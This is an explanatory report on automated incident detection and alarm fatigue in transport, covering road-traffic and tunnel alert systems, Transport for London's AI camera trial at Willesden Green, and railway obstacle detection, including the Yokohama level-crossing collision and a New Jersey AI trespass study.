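The survey recorded what managers and senior staff said about their systems, but did not measure the alerts or how operators responded to them. It also predates modern deep learning. Still, other evidence is consistent with its findings. Caltrans' *Preliminary Investigation*, a literature summary for California's transport department, cites a 2008 paper that attributed limited use in England to false alerts and the extra work they made for operators. PIARC's *Automatic Incident Detection (AID)* likewise attributes the mixed success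 of traffic-flow algorithms mainly to false alerts.

Switching off a whole system also disables the detectors that work. The Federal Highway Administration guidelines recommend letting operators mark an individual sensor as suspect or broken, so that maintenance crews learn of the fault. Staff could then silence that sensor until it is repaired and keep the rest in use.

### The traffic-operator simulator experiments

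In the 1990s, the Georgia Institute of Technology built a simulated traffic control room for the Federal Highway Administration. Sobhi and Kelly, in *ATMS Human Factors Experiments Produce Design Guidelines*, describe a network of 13 computers that could run up to four operator desks. A projector showed a traffic map at the front of the room, and small monitors showed simulated camera views from any of 60 places on the road network. A computer model of Atlanta's traffic controlled the vehicles in these views. The researchers also simulated the incident detector so that they could set its error rates. The results therefore do not depend on whether a real detector would use AI.

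Participants had to find incidents, confirm them on camera and record their locations. The researchers compared detection with and without automatic alerts. Operators could also use a map that turned red where traffic was moving poorly. When an alert arrived, the system selected the most suitable camera. The operator then checked the picture and either reported the incident or removed the alert with one click on a "reject" button.

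Automatic alerts improved detection and confirmation of incidents and helped operators record the location correctly. Without the alerts, a common mistake was to report an incident on the wrong side of a divided highway.

The researchers then examined how the detector's settings affected operators' performance in the simulator. Operators performed better, and liked the system more, when it missed as few incidents as possible and reported them quickly, even though this meant more false alerts. In a follow-on experiment, the researchers raised the detection rate and the false alarm rate further. Performance improved again, and they found no evidence that the additional false alerts increased workload or made operators perform worse. Road authorities often tune their algorithms the other way, accepting more misses or slower detection to reduce false alerts.

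The better systems in these experiments also found more incidents, and the benefit of those detections may have outweighed any harm from the false alerts. The experiments therefore do not show that false alerts are harmless on their own. The researchers would have had to change the false alarm rate while keeping the detection rate and speed the same to isolate the effect of false alerts.

Sobhi and Kelly do not state the number of participants, the length of the sessions or the error rates, so readers cannot tell whether a "high" false alarm rate meant three false alerts an hour or thirty. The guidelines based on the experiments recommend the highest practical detection rate and the shortest practical delay, but set no limit on false alerts. Finding no evidence of extra workload also does not prove there was none, especially if few people took part.

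### Would the result hold on a long shift?

An experiment needs enough incidents to measure how well people respond, so a simulator session usually contains far more of them per hour than a night shift in a tunnel. Participants find a real incident on some of their checks, while an operator on a quiet road might reject false alerts for weeks before a real one came. A volunteer in a short session also has little time to become bored or to learn that checking rarely turns up an incident.

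Real operators also answer phones, talk to patrols and manage ongoing incidents. The guidelines therefore advise that a new alert should not interrupt an operator who is still completing a report. In a busy control room, however, an alert held in a list may go unanswered for a long time.

The result depended on the quick check, as Sobhi and Kelly point out. In another experiment described in the Federal Highway Administration's *Human Factors in Advanced Traffic Management Systems (ATMS)* (1996), operators found incidents faster with preset camera views than when they had to choose the view manually. Staff who must search for the right camera, or who have no camera covering the site, should not be expected to tolerate as many false alerts.

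The simulator and survey findings are therefore compatible. A low alert threshold can help operators who receive a manageable number of false alerts and can reject each one at a glance. Many control rooms in the survey may have lacked one or both of those conditions.

A further simulator experiment shows that the type of check also matters. The computer proposed plans, or sets of messages for electronic road signs, which operators had to approve before the messages appeared. Operators rarely found the subtle errors in these plans. A camera picture gives an operator separate evidence about the road, but a proposed plan can look sensible even if one of its messages is wrong. Sobhi and Kelly concluded that if the plans were generally adequate, having operators check the content added little.

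### When an alert closes a tunnel

A false alert that only brings up a camera picture takes a few seconds of the operator's time, but one that automatically closed a tunnel would be far more disruptive. Citilog reported eight false alerts a day for its older software. If each one closed the French tunnel for ten minutes, the tunnel would be shut for 80 minutes a day. With the deep-learning system this would fall to 24 minutes, which would still be unacceptable on most roads. The Mestarintunneli carries more than 80,000 vehicles a day, or about 56 a minute on average, so closing it in both directions for ten minutes would hold up some 560 vehicles, and more at rush hour.

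Fintraffic therefore has an operator check the situation before choosing a pre-programmed response, such as lowering the speed limit, displaying warning signs, or closing one lane or the whole tunnel. This division of work fits the simulator results, because the operator judges a camera picture and does not have to find mistakes in a new plan during an emergency. Staff test and adjust the tunnel's systems for six months after it opens or is renewed, partly by staging incidents at night while the tunnel is closed.

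Milder responses can come before the operator has finished checking the alarm, as on England's motorways, where the radar system displays a warning of an obstruction during the check. However, the Federal Highway Administration guidelines warn that drivers may disregard real warnings after too many false ones, so drivers as well as operators can develop alarm fatigue.

A fire makes it harder to decide whether to close the tunnel. Smoke may block the camera picture the operator needs to confirm the alert, and more vehicles enter the tunnel while the operator tries. Infrared cameras can see through some of the smoke, and PIARC notes that radar works in all tunnel conditions. A tunnel owner could also allow closure without a clear picture when a stopped-vehicle alert is followed by a heat or smoke alert at the same place. Two different sensors are less likely to give a false alert together than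 one camera alone, provided that the same fault or disturbance does not affect both.

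## AI video alerts at Willesden Green station in London

From October 2022 to the end of September 2023, Transport for London used AI to analyse live camera footage at Willesden Green, an Underground station on the Jubilee line. The system alerted station supervisors when it detected events such as a passenger falling or someone standing too near the platform edge. Supervisors received just over 19,000 alerts, acknowledged about 60% and marked only 1% as wrong. Yet some of the correct alerts frustrated them so much that Transport for London switched off the detector that produced them. The fullest account is Transport for London's own report on the trial, *Smart Stations Willesden Green Station End of PoC Review* ("PoC" stands for proof of concept).

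### Old cameras, new software

Transport for London took the idea from Network Rail, which runs Britain's main railway infrastructure and had tried similar software at London Waterloo and elsewhere. Network Rail had found that a large central station caused problems for its engineers and that new cameras were very expensive. Transport for London therefore chose Willesden Green, a smaller station with many passengers and few staff, and kept its roughly 20-year-old analogue cameras. Before the pandemic, passengers made about 25,000 entries and exits there each day.

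A computer at the station ran machine-learning models on pictures from 24 cameras. Staff spent many days acting out the behaviour the models had to learn, such as falling on the stairs. Because the picture quality was poor, the team marked out a region of the picture for most detectors, and an event outside that region was unlikely to trigger an alert. Direct sunlight and deep shadows over the benches also interfered with detection.

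The project team began with 77 possible uses and rated 33 of them as high or medium priority. After discussions with station staff and specialists, it settled on 11 groups of uses containing 30 separate triggers. Of these, 21 would alert staff immediately and nine would only collect data, for example on how many people brought prams to a station without a lift. Some triggers had time limits, such as 30 seconds beyond the yellow line or ten minutes on a bench. Transport for London based some of these limits on how people had behaved before suicide attempts on its network.

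### How alerts reached the supervisors

Alerts appeared on a dashboard that supervisors could open on a desktop computer or an iPad. The station office had only one desktop screen, which staff already needed for other applications, so the team fixed a large iPad beside it to show each alert as a pop-up. The supervisor could then look at one or more still pictures, with the faces blurred, and choose one of three labels:

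- "Valid (Action Required)" meant that the detection was correct and the supervisor needed to do something.
- "Valid (No Action Required)" meant that the detection was correct but needed no response, as when a member of staff entered a restricted area.
- "Invalid" meant that the detection was wrong.

The second label identifies nuisance alerts, which most of the road and rail systems described so far did not record separately. Transport for London could have used the label to calculate what share of alerts were correct but useless, but its report doesn't include that figure.

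### What the 19,000 alerts were

The system generated more than 44,000 alerts. About 25,000 of these were only for collecting data, and the software acknowledged them automatically. The other 19,000 or so went to supervisors in real time, whether they were right or wrong. Some later articles wrongly say that nearly half of the system's alerts were false, apparently because 19,000 is 43% of 44,000.

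The table shows the published totals for the main detectors. They include alerts from staged events, which inflate some of the figures.

| Detector | Alerts | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Fare evasion | Over 26,000 | Data only |
| Entry to closed areas | About 7,000 | Alert staff |
| Prams | 4,276 | Data only |
| Over 30 seconds beyond the yellow line | 2,194 | Alert staff |
| Over ten minutes on a bench | 1,953 | Alert staff |
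| Unfolded bikes and e-scooters | 644 | Alert staff |
| Passengers unable to get in, out or up the stairs | 127 | Alert staff |
| Unattended items | 76 | Alert staff |
| Raised arms | 66 | Alert staff |
| Wheelchairs | 59 | Alert staff |
| Weapons | 6 | Alert staff |
| Smoking and vaping | 4 | Alert staff |

These totals do not quite fit the split between 25,000 alerts for data only and 19,000 for staff. Fare evasion, prams and heavy luggage, all for data only, account for about 30,500 alerts, which leaves about 13,500 for staff. The 19,000 may include several thousand early fare-evasion alerts, because the team at first planned to have revenue staff acknowledge those by hand.

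Over 365 days, 44,000 alerts average about 120 a day, and 19,000 average about 52. Transport for London reports an average of 55 a day for staff, close to the 59 a day in the M25 radar trial. If the true number was 13,500, supervisors received about 37 a day.

Average alert counts are a poor guide to any particular shift, however, because the system kept changing. The team introduced detectors one at a time, starting with litter, and later switched some off. The system also had outages, including several days offline after it used up its mobile data allowance. Fare-evasion alerts averaged 78 a day from November to September but 127 a day in June, and exceeded 300 on some days. Judging the supervisors' workload would require the number of alerts per shift for each month, excluding staged events.

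### What Transport for London measured

Supervisors marked 1% of alerts as invalid, but there are good reasons to doubt that the false discovery rate was that low. It would have been 1% if supervisors had checked every alert and labelled it correctly, which would be far better than in any of the road trials described earlier.

Supervisors left up to 40% of the alerts unacknowledged, and nobody has published a check of those. The labels on the rest also seem inconsistent with the team's reason for switching off the bike and e-scooter detector, which was "high numbers of false alerts". Supervisors acknowledged 63% of the 720 alerts in the crime category, 644 of which were for bikes and scooters, so they must have acknowledged at least 370 of those. But the 1% of alerts labelled as errors is only 190, even counted across all 19,000. Either supervisors labelled many of the bike and scooter errors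 as something else, or fewer of those alerts were wrong than the team's description suggests.

The labels also record whether the behaviour occurred, not whether anyone was in danger. A tired commuter who sits on a bench for 11 minutes produces a valid alert. The alert is meant to help staff notice people at risk of suicide, but very few people on benches are at risk. So even if almost all of a detector's alerts are valid, they may rarely lead staff to a vulnerable person.

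There is even less evidence about how many incidents the system missed. The team ran staged tests and checked recordings for missed incidents, but Transport for London did not publish a detection rate for any detector. The best clue comes from fare evasion, where the team found missed incidents in several hours of recordings and used them to train the models further. There was then a "huge increase" in alerts, so the early version must have missed many incidents.

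The station's records could have provided a partial check on other detectors. Staff continued to enter incidents in a logbook and an electronic reporting system, so the team could have searched these for falls without a matching alert. This would have given a minimum number of falls the software missed, since it would have excluded any that staff missed too.

Supervisors also needed to know that the system was working before they could take an absence of alerts to mean there were no hazards. A few days after the system went online, the team noticed that staged events were not producing alerts and found that one of the two graphics processors had failed. The team later introduced reports on whether each camera was online and how many frames a second the system was processing. Outage warnings were e-mailed to the project team, so a supervisor who saw no alerts on the dashboard might not have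 known that the system had stopped working.

### Litter and other accurate alerts that staff did not want

The first detector to go live looked for litter. Transport for London describes it as very accurate, and it correctly detected newspapers and paper cups that passengers left behind. But the station already had a regular cleaning schedule, and the many alerts frustrated staff. The team disabled the detector after staff complained.

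The litter detector was one of the trial's better ones by the usual technical measures, but its alerts were a nuisance because a paper cup rarely needs a supervisor's attention before the next scheduled clean. A more accurate model would only have produced more of these alerts. The team might have kept the detector by sending its results to cleaners, or by limiting it to litter that could trip someone, but it does not report trying either.

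The alerts for closed areas had a similar problem. About 62% of these 7,000 alerts came from the gates at the ends of the platforms, beyond which passengers are not allowed. Some trains finish their journey at Willesden Green, and their drivers triggered an alert whenever they walked through one particular gate. The team had not realised how often this happened. It removed that gate from the system and kept the other alerts, which staff found extremely useful. This meant that passengers using that gate no longer triggered alerts either. With access to the timetable, the software might have ignored only the expected drivers.

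Staff had not asked for the bike detector, but the team wanted to see whether it would work. The models could not tell an e-scooter from a child's scooter, or an unfolded bike from what Transport for London calls a "normal bike". Unlike the litter errors, these errors could have been reduced with a better model, though it might then have produced more alerts that staff had never wanted.

### Children who followed their parents through the gates

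The fare-evasion models flagged people who jumped over a gate, crawled under it, pushed it open or followed another passenger through. Alerts for following another passenger rose sharply at school travel times because children went through the gates with their parents. The models correctly detected two people passing together but wrongly classified this as fare evasion.

The team marked these alerts as invalid and changed the software to ignore tailgating by anyone shorter than the gate. This simple rule removes a large group of errors, but it also hides any real fare evasion by people below that height. Transport for London does not say how many alerts the change removed.

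Station staff never received fare-evasion alerts, because the trade unions and the project team were concerned that confronting passengers could lead to violence. Revenue staff were going to acknowledge the alerts instead, but there were too many, so the software began acknowledging them automatically. The team also cited the models' "high accuracy" as a reason for this but gave no figure. After that, nobody routinely checked whether fare-evasion alerts were correct, although this detector produced the most alerts.

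In the second half of the trial, Transport for London stopped blurring the faces in these pictures so that inspectors could identify repeat offenders. Inspectors needed station staff to report people they had seen evading fares, so that they could match those reports with the alerts. Staff submitted only a handful of reports, too few to build a case against anyone. Tens of thousands of detections had little effect on enforcement because staff did not have the time or opportunity to make the reports.

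### Raised arms and people on the floor

The team wanted to detect aggression but did not have enough training data, so it trained a model to detect raised arms instead, since people often raise their arms in a violent confrontation. People also raise their arms for many harmless reasons, and O'Malley reports in *Test tube* that this sometimes caused false positives.

The detector produced 66 alerts, a count that includes any from staged events. Transport for London recorded no workplace violence at the station during the trial, so none of the alerts could have been for a reported attack on staff. A supervisor could reasonably have labelled many of them valid because someone had raised their arms, even though the detector had not found any aggression.

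The team also presented raised arms as a way for staff to call for help if they could not reach their radio. O'Malley writes that staff could assume help would be on the way. That assumption is dangerous because supervisors left more than a third of crime alerts unacknowledged and sometimes acknowledged alerts hours or days late. An employee under attack would need a signal that someone had a duty to answer at once.

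There is better evidence that the detector for people on the floor was useful. It found several passengers who had fallen and needed help. It also produced alerts for people sitting with their legs over the platform edge and for rough sleepers and beggars at the entrances. Staff used those alerts to watch the situation from the office and offer help. The model detected a body position, so the supervisor had to work out from the picture whether the person was injured, in danger or asleep. The report does not give the number of alerts for each situation or how quickly help arrived after a fall.

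### Testing a weapons detector without weapons incidents

Nobody reported a weapons incident at the station during the trial, so the team could test the detector only on staged events. When the station was closed, a police firearms officer stood in various places holding a machete or a handgun. Transport for London was pleased with the results, given the picture quality, but did not publish the number of tests or how often the system detected the weapon.

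The six weapons alerts probably all came from these tests. If so, the system gave no false weapons alerts in a year of normal service, which is useful evidence that it would not overload staff. The alerts give almost no evidence about how often the system misses weapons. Even if there were six tests and the system passed them all, a detector that misses four weapons in ten would do the same about 5% of the time. The tests were also easier than real conditions, because the officer held the weapon in view in an empty station. A passenger carrying a knife is more likely to hide it, and other people may block the camera.

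A detector that raises few alerts may be missing events. The system at Willesden Green raised only four alerts for smoking and vaping in a year, but thousands of passengers use the station each day, so people probably smoked or vaped more often than that. The old cameras may have been unable to show a small object in someone's hand.

### How supervisors used the alerts

Transport for London had agreed with the trade unions that using the dashboard would be voluntary and that managers would not use it to measure staff performance. 25 supervisors and managers used it. From their feedback, the team identified three types of user. Some supervisors valued the alerts and used the system on every shift. Others seldom worked at Willesden Green and forgot their login details or how the system worked. A small group did not want to use it.

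More than 300 of the alerts led a supervisor to make an extra announcement asking passengers to stand behind the yellow line. If these were all yellow-line alerts, about one in seven yellow-line alerts led to an announcement. Transport for London did not measure whether the announcements reduced injuries, and one station would have had too few serious accidents in a year to show an effect.

Supervisors acknowledged only 36% of the safeguarding alerts, which covered the yellow line, benches, loitering and leaning over the edge. The trial report doesn't explain why this was so much lower than the 63% for crime alerts, most of which concerned bikes and scooters. A simple cry-wolf effect would have produced the opposite pattern, because the bike detector had the worse reputation for accuracy. Supervisors may have seen less need to act on another person sitting on a bench. The team also switched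 off the bike detector after several months, so its alerts came while interest in the trial was still high.

Acknowledgements fell in the later months. Alarm fatigue could explain this, but so could changes to the rota, forgotten passwords and the loss of novelty in a voluntary trial. Excessive workload from the alerts is a less likely cause, since checking 55 a day at 30 seconds each would take less than half an hour. However, supervisors had other duties and could not always watch the screen. Monthly acknowledgement rates for each detector would help to separate these explanations.

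Some supervisors acknowledged alerts hours or days afterwards, which raised the average response time. The team then had the software automatically acknowledge any alert after an hour. This kept old alerts from distorting the average, but it also hid the slowest responses. The Washington Metro's computer similarly cleared alarms that controllers had not answered.

The team also reduced the number of alerts by switching off every trigger except person on track during the night shift, because supervisors said they already knew who was in the closed station. For future projects, Transport for London recommended making the system an essential part of supervisors' equipment and ensuring that they acknowledge every alert. Clear responsibility would probably help, as it seems to have done in the M62 radar trial, but supervisors can acknowledge an alert without looking at the picture. Requiring them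 to acknowledge every alert about litter would also have made the litter problem worse.

### AI station alerts since 2023

In December 2023 Transport for London (TfL) planned to expand the fare-evasion trial, according to Lydall's *AI trials on Tube to tackle the £130m scourge of fare dodging*. A spokesperson told O'Malley that TfL was considering a second phase but had not decided to extend the technology to other stations, and that any wider use would depend on a full consultation.

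By January 2025, the priority in London had moved to accidents at the platform edge. The BBC's *TfL aims to use more AI to improve platform safety* reported plans for more trials that year, alongside an existing one at Custom House station to detect people and objects on the track.

One of the new projects combines video analysis with ultrasonic sensors to detect falls and obstructions at the platform edge on the Piccadilly line, where curved platforms make detection harder. Transport for London's procurement notice *Platform Train Interface (PTI) Safety Detection System* (2025) proposed a £360,000 contract with Bosch for a "shadow trial" outside live operation, followed by a live trial if the first phase succeeded. Its contract notice *Platform Train Interface Trial* (July 2026) describes a more limited project, with laboratory tests and then a shadow trial at one station, and does not mention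 a live phase.

Police began a separate trial of live facial recognition at selected stations in 2026. Transport for London supports the trial, which produces alerts about people on a police watchlist, not about hazards. The Willesden Green system did not use facial recognition.

Transport for London has also been running a shadow phase for AI cameras at three Central line stations since December 2025. In a letter to a coroner, *Inquest touching the death of Brian Mitchell* (2026), its commissioner explained that staff would not respond to these alerts while the system was still producing false ones. The live phase will start only once the team has confidence in the system's accuracy. At Willesden Green, by contrast, supervisors received litter and bike alerts while the team was still finding out which detectors were useful. A shadow phase lets engineers count false alerts among real passengers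 without trying the staff's patience. To learn which correct alerts staff will find useless, the team would also have to show them a sample and ask.

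## Detecting people and obstacles on railway tracks

A train travelling at 120 km/h needs about half a kilometre to stop, so an alert about a person or vehicle on the track is useful only if the train brakes early enough. In Yokohama, Japan, in 2019, a laser detector that did not use AI detected a truck on a level crossing about 44 seconds before a train hit it. By the time the train driver could see the warning, he had less than two seconds to start emergency braking. In a New Jersey trial of an AI camera system, 31% of alerts over 272 days were false, which would be far too many if each one stopped a train.

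### Who acts on the alert

Railways can use track detectors in three main ways. At a level crossing, the detector can send its output to the interlocking, the equipment that prevents signals from showing a dangerous combination. The signal before the crossing then stays red until the barriers are down and the detector finds the crossing clear. A camera system can instead send an alert to a control centre, where an operator looks at the picture and decides whether to stop trains. Railways can also put the sensors on the train to warn the driver.

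| | Crossing detector that keeps the signal red | Camera alert to a control centre | On-train warning to the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can reject a false alert | Signaller, after checking that the crossing is clear | Control centre operator, from the picture | Driver, by looking ahead |
| Time to decide | Minutes, since the train waits at the signal | Usually less than a minute | A few seconds at high speed |
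| Cost of a false alert | Delay to trains and road traffic | A quick check, or a stopped service if the picture is unclear | Needless braking |
| Cost of a miss by the detector | The signal can clear with the crossing blocked | Nobody stops the train unless someone else reports the hazard | The driver has to spot the hazard unaided |

The first arrangement gives people the most time, but it relies on the signaller to respect the red signal. RAIB's *Passenger train collision with a road vehicle at Redcar level crossing* (2025), a report by Britain's rail accident investigators, describes a signaller who forgot that a crossing was open to road traffic. The interlocking correctly kept the signal at red, but the signaller, unable to clear it, authorised the train to pass, and the train hit a car. The accident did not involve obstacle detection or AI, but the same thing could happen with an obstacle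 detector. If false alerts often held signals at red, signallers would have more reason to assume that the next one was also a fault.

### Radar, lidar and cameras

The oldest vehicle detectors are wire loops under the surface, which respond only to metal and so miss pedestrians. Yan and Bengtsson (2026) review the alternatives in *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions*.

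Radar sends out radio waves and measures their reflections. The waves are millimetres to centimetres long, so they pass through fog, rain and dust much better than light does, and radar works equally well in the dark. But its images are coarse, and echoes from buildings and trees can hide an obstacle or look like one. In one field comparison that Yan and Bengtsson cite, radar detected more obstacles than cameras, especially at long range, but it sometimes merged two neighbouring objects into one. This error matters little if either object alone is reason enough to stop a train.

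Lidar works like radar but uses laser light. It times the reflections to build a three-dimensional set of points, which shows an object's size and position far more precisely than radar can, and it also works in the dark. But snowflakes, raindrops and fog scatter laser light, which weakens the reflection from a real obstacle and can create false points in the air.

Cameras record shape, colour and texture, so a neural network can tell a person from a car. As in road tunnels, rain, snow and shadows can cause errors, and a network may miss kinds of objects that were not in its training data. Yan and Bengtsson link false alarms about shadows to a single camera's lack of depth information. A pair of cameras can measure depth. Darkness is also a problem, but thermal cameras can detect a warm body at night, and a railway can install lights that switch on as a train approaches.

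A detector also has to ignore harmless objects such as newspapers and falling snow. Draft Swedish rules would require detectors to find a human-sized object reliably while ignoring paper and accumulated snow. A detector can't identify harmless objects by size alone, because an empty cardboard box can be as large as a crouching person.

### Requiring two sensors to agree

Using two sensors can reduce either false alerts or misses, depending on the rule for combining their outputs. Suppose a railway checks a crossing once before each of 200 trains a day. Its camera detects 95% of obstacles and gives a false alert in 1% of checks when the crossing is clear. Its radar detects 90% and gives a false alert in 2%. Assume the errors are independent, so a mistake by one sensor does not make a mistake by the other more likely.

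If both sensors have to agree, the system detects 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, of obstacles and gives a false alarm on 0.01 × 0.02, or 0.02%, of clear checks. If either sensor is enough, it misses only 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%, of obstacles but gives a false alarm on 1 − 0.99 × 0.98, or about 3%, of clear checks.

| Rule | Obstacles missed per 1,000 | False alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 50 | 2 a day |
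| Radar alone | 100 | 4 a day |
| Both must agree | 145 | 1 every 25 days |
| Either is enough | 5 | 6 a day |

Requiring both sensors to agree nearly eliminates false alerts but misses one obstacle in seven. Alerting when either sensor detects something catches almost every obstacle but produces about 600 false alerts every 100 days.

In practice, two sensors' errors are seldom independent. If objects such as large sheets of plastic set off both sensors at just one check in 1,000, the "both must agree" rule would give a false alert about every four days instead of every 25. If 2% of obstacles were too small or too well hidden for either sensor, the sensors could never detect more than 98% under the "either is enough" rule. Sensors that fail for different reasons are therefore more useful than two of the same kind. A railway can also use both rules at once, showing an operator a picture when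 one sensor detects something and stopping the train when both do.

### The Yokohama collision

On 5 September 2019, a truck about 12 metres long got stuck while trying to turn from a narrow road onto a crossing beside Kanagawa-shimmachi station, and an express train with about 500 passengers hit it. The truck driver died, and 75 passengers and both train crew members were injured. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2021) reconstructs the accident from the records of the train, the crossing and a surveillance camera.

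The crossing had a laser detector, a form of lidar, that began checking for obstacles four seconds after the road warning started. When it detected one, or when someone pressed an emergency button, three sets of flashing red lights beside the track signalled train drivers to stop. The equipment was not connected to the train's brakes.

| Seconds before the collision | Train's distance from the crossing | Event |
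|---|---|---|
| 48 | | Road warning starts |
| 44 | 1,290 m | Detector finds the truck and the red lights start flashing |
| 21 | 572 m | First point from which the driver could see the lights |
| 17 | 422 m | Driver applies the normal brake |
| 11 | 244 m | Driver applies the emergency brake |
| 7 | | Truck moves onto the train's track |
| 0 | 0 m | Train hits the truck at about 62 km/h |

To stop in time, the driver had to apply the emergency brake within about 1.8 seconds of the lights coming into view. They flashed every 0.7 seconds, so he had at most three flashes to notice them, recognise them and act. The railway had placed the lights according to the train's braking distance, without allowing the driver time to confirm what he saw. Masts beside the track also blocked his view intermittently.

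The driver took about four seconds to brake. In a later test, a driver who knew that the lights would be on also took about four seconds, although that train ran at night and at only 40 km/h. This makes inattention a weak explanation for the delay.

Alarm fatigue is also a weak explanation, because the lights had disrupted trains at this crossing only three times in the previous five years, though nearly 700 trains a day used it. Someone had pressed the button when nothing was there, a member of the public had entered the crossing, and a faulty sensor had caused a false alert. If anything, the rarity of the signal slowed the response. The Japan Transport Safety Board thought it difficult to respond at once to a signal that appears suddenly and unpredictably.

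The driver's choice of brake made the crash worse, but the train would have hit the truck with either brake. The company's rules required drivers to stop promptly but let them choose between the normal and emergency brakes. When he first braked, the train was 422 metres from the crossing, and even the emergency brake would have needed about 477 metres to stop it. With steady braking, the train would have hit the truck at roughly 40 km/h instead of 62.

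The driver lost more time earlier, when the lights flashed for 21 seconds where nobody on the train could see them. The train covered another 718 metres in that time. A warning in the cab would have given the driver those 21 seconds.

The railway changed its rules so that drivers must normally use the emergency brake as soon as they notice the flashing lights. It also added another set of lights at this crossing and required extra distance when positioning such lights elsewhere. These changes give drivers more time, but drivers still have to see the lights and react. The Japan Transport Safety Board therefore recommended that railways study warnings inside the train and links to automatic braking.

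### Stopping trains automatically

Automatic braking would almost certainly have prevented the Yokohama collision, because the train was 1,290 metres away when the detector found the truck and needed about 510 metres to stop. It would probably have caused few needless delays, since the detector's own faults had disrupted trains only once in five years. But that record may omit brief false alerts that delayed no train, and with automatic braking some of those would have stopped a train.

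The detector gave so few false alerts partly because its task was limited. The railway's standard required it to find cars and larger vehicles, and the system could detect objects at least a metre long, wide and high. It also checked the crossing only when a train was coming. A detector that had to find a child or a person lying on the track would need a lower threshold and would give more false alerts.

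Emergency braking can itself hurt passengers who are standing. Some passengers on the Yokohama train did not realise that it was about to stop, and the conductor was still reaching for the microphone when it crashed. The Japan Transport Safety Board suggested that an automatic announcement triggered by the emergency brake could reduce injuries.

### Camera alerts to a control centre

London's Docklands Light Railway is automated, so a passenger who falls onto the track cannot count on a driver to notice. At its Custom House station, the operating company has tried AI that checks security camera images for people and objects on the rails while ignoring trains. Keolis' *Artificial intelligence improves safety along the railway of the Docklands Light Railway* (2022), an article by one of the operating company's owners, explains that the software helps identify false positives and alerts the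 control centre if necessary. According to the article, the cameras' performance strongly affects how much operating teams trust the system.

The published accounts of the trial, including ActonW3's *TfL Plans Use of AI to Identify Risks on Platforms* (2025), do not give the number of alerts, the share that were false or the number of people the system missed. They also differ on who receives the alerts. ActonW3 names control centre staff, while a press report in Keolis' *We were delighted that a trial we delivered at Customs House station* refers to station staff. This matters because station staff can look at the track themselves but may have to contact the control centre before anyone can stop a train.

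An invented example shows how an operator's check can leave too little time to stop a train. Trains enter a station every two minutes at 50 km/h and brake at one metre per second squared, so they need about 96 metres to stop. The camera system detects a fall at once, but the operator needs 20 seconds to check the picture and another 20 to get the brakes applied. The alert must therefore come at least 47 seconds before the train would arrive. If falls happen at random times, about four in ten happen too late for the train to stop. With automatic braking, about one in 17 would happen too late, but every false alert would stop a train.

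The Utah Transit Authority chose to have staff confirm alarms. It installed rotating thermal cameras at six places on its light rail and commuter lines, and a classification algorithm decides which detections to send to the control room with video. Staes (2025), in *FTA Safety Research Demonstration Projects*, a presentation on trials for the US Federal Transit Administration (FTA), reports that infrared cameras alone gave too many false alerts, so the agency added radar. Staff still had to check alarms before relying on them. The presentation doesn't include the alert counts needed to judge how much the radar helped.

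The Utah system also could not diagnose its own faults, so it could stop working without the operators knowing, as at Willesden Green. At Yokohama, by contrast, a faulty sensor had caused a stop signal and a two-minute delay.

The system's effect on safety is still uncertain. The agency had averaged six or seven suicides a year and recorded three in the first ten months of 2024. A number that low would occur by chance about one time in five. The agency had also put up illuminated signs with a crisis helpline number, which may have contributed to the drop.

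In a summary of a Los Angeles test of a track intrusion detector for metro platforms, FTA (2021) judged that the system could alert staff and safety systems, despite a few misses. It considered the detector potentially ready for use once the transit authority had adjusted its expectations about those misses. The misses may be acceptable where the detector only supplements drivers and staff, but they would make it unwise to assume that the track is clear whenever there is no alert.

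### AI at a New Jersey crossing

The Federal Railroad Administration's *Development of Railroad Trespassing Database Using Artificial Intelligence* provides much better data, from an AI system that Rutgers University developed to study trespassing. The system analysed 272 days of live video from a commuter rail crossing in New Jersey between January 2021 and January 2022. Trespassing here meant entering the crossing after its warning lights had started, and most trespassers were in cars.

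The software first checked whether the warning lights were on. A neural network called YOLO then drew boxes around people and vehicles and gave each one a confidence score, and a tracking program followed them from frame to frame. If a person or vehicle entered a marked area while the lights were on, the system recorded a trespass.

Researchers reviewed all 29,252 detections and found that 9,198 (31%) were false, or about 34 false alerts a day alongside 74 true ones. The 31% is a false discovery rate, although the Federal Railroad Administration calls it a "false positive rate".

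| Cause of false alerts | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| Software wrongly judged that the warning lights were on | 80% |
| Same trespasser counted more than once | 10% |
| Police or railway workers with permission to be there | 5% |
| Something else mistaken for a trespasser | 5% |

Headlights shining on the crossing's warning lights could make the software treat the warning as active and record ordinary traffic as trespassing. The neural network's mistakes about objects were a minor problem. The researchers fixed much of the headlight problem by checking the lights' flashing rhythm as well as their brightness. With other adjustments and retraining, the share of alerts that were false fell to as low as 8%, or about six a day if the number of true alerts stayed the same. A direct electrical connection to the crossing equipment could have avoided the headlight problem altogether.

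About 90% of the alerts about authorized people, roughly 400, came on one day, when police were directing traffic through the malfunctioning crossing. An operator would have received them just when the crossing most needed attention.

The team watched all the footage from three separate days to look for misses and found none. If those days had an average number of trespasses, the system detected all of the roughly 220 that occurred, which is consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 1.4%. However, three days cannot cover every kind of weather. The team had tuned the system to avoid misses because they could remove false alerts by hand afterwards.

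A control centre could not use these alerts in the same way. Even with no false alerts, it would have received 74 a day from one crossing, mostly about drivers and pedestrians who crossed late and were soon gone. Alerts about anyone still on the track shortly before a train was due would be far fewer and more useful. On a stretch of open track in North Carolina, the same system recorded 476 trespasses in about 300 days, or about 1.6 a day. One false alert a day there would make up about 40% of all alerts.

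Rutgers also tested its AI at four transit crossings from September 2022 to February 2023. Staes reports more than 47,000 violations at the two light rail crossings, about 130 a day at each. The system could not filter out authorised workers, and it sometimes had to be retrained because of glare and bad weather.

### Warning the driver from the train

Sensors on the train can cover the whole route without equipment at every crossing, but their range is limited. Giannico, Nesti and colleagues (2026) note in *Integrating Object Detection, LiDAR-Enhanced Depth Estimation, and Segmentation Models for Railway Environments* that a train at high speed often needs more distance to stop than its sensors can cover. If a system detected a person 200 metres ahead of a train at 120 km/h, the driver would have six seconds, which is too little time to stop. At 40 km/h, with the braking measured at Yokohama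 and one second to react, the train could stop in about 75 metres. On-train detection is therefore most useful in stations and yards and on slow approaches to crossings.

Giannico and colleagues propose a system that runs three neural networks on each camera image. One marks the track, another outlines and names objects, and the third estimates distances, which the system then corrects using lidar measurements. The software widens the marked track on both sides and highlights any object that overlaps the widened area. The driver decides whether to stop, slow down or ignore the warning. A wide margin would produce needless warnings about people standing safely on platforms, while a narrow one could miss someone about to step onto the track.

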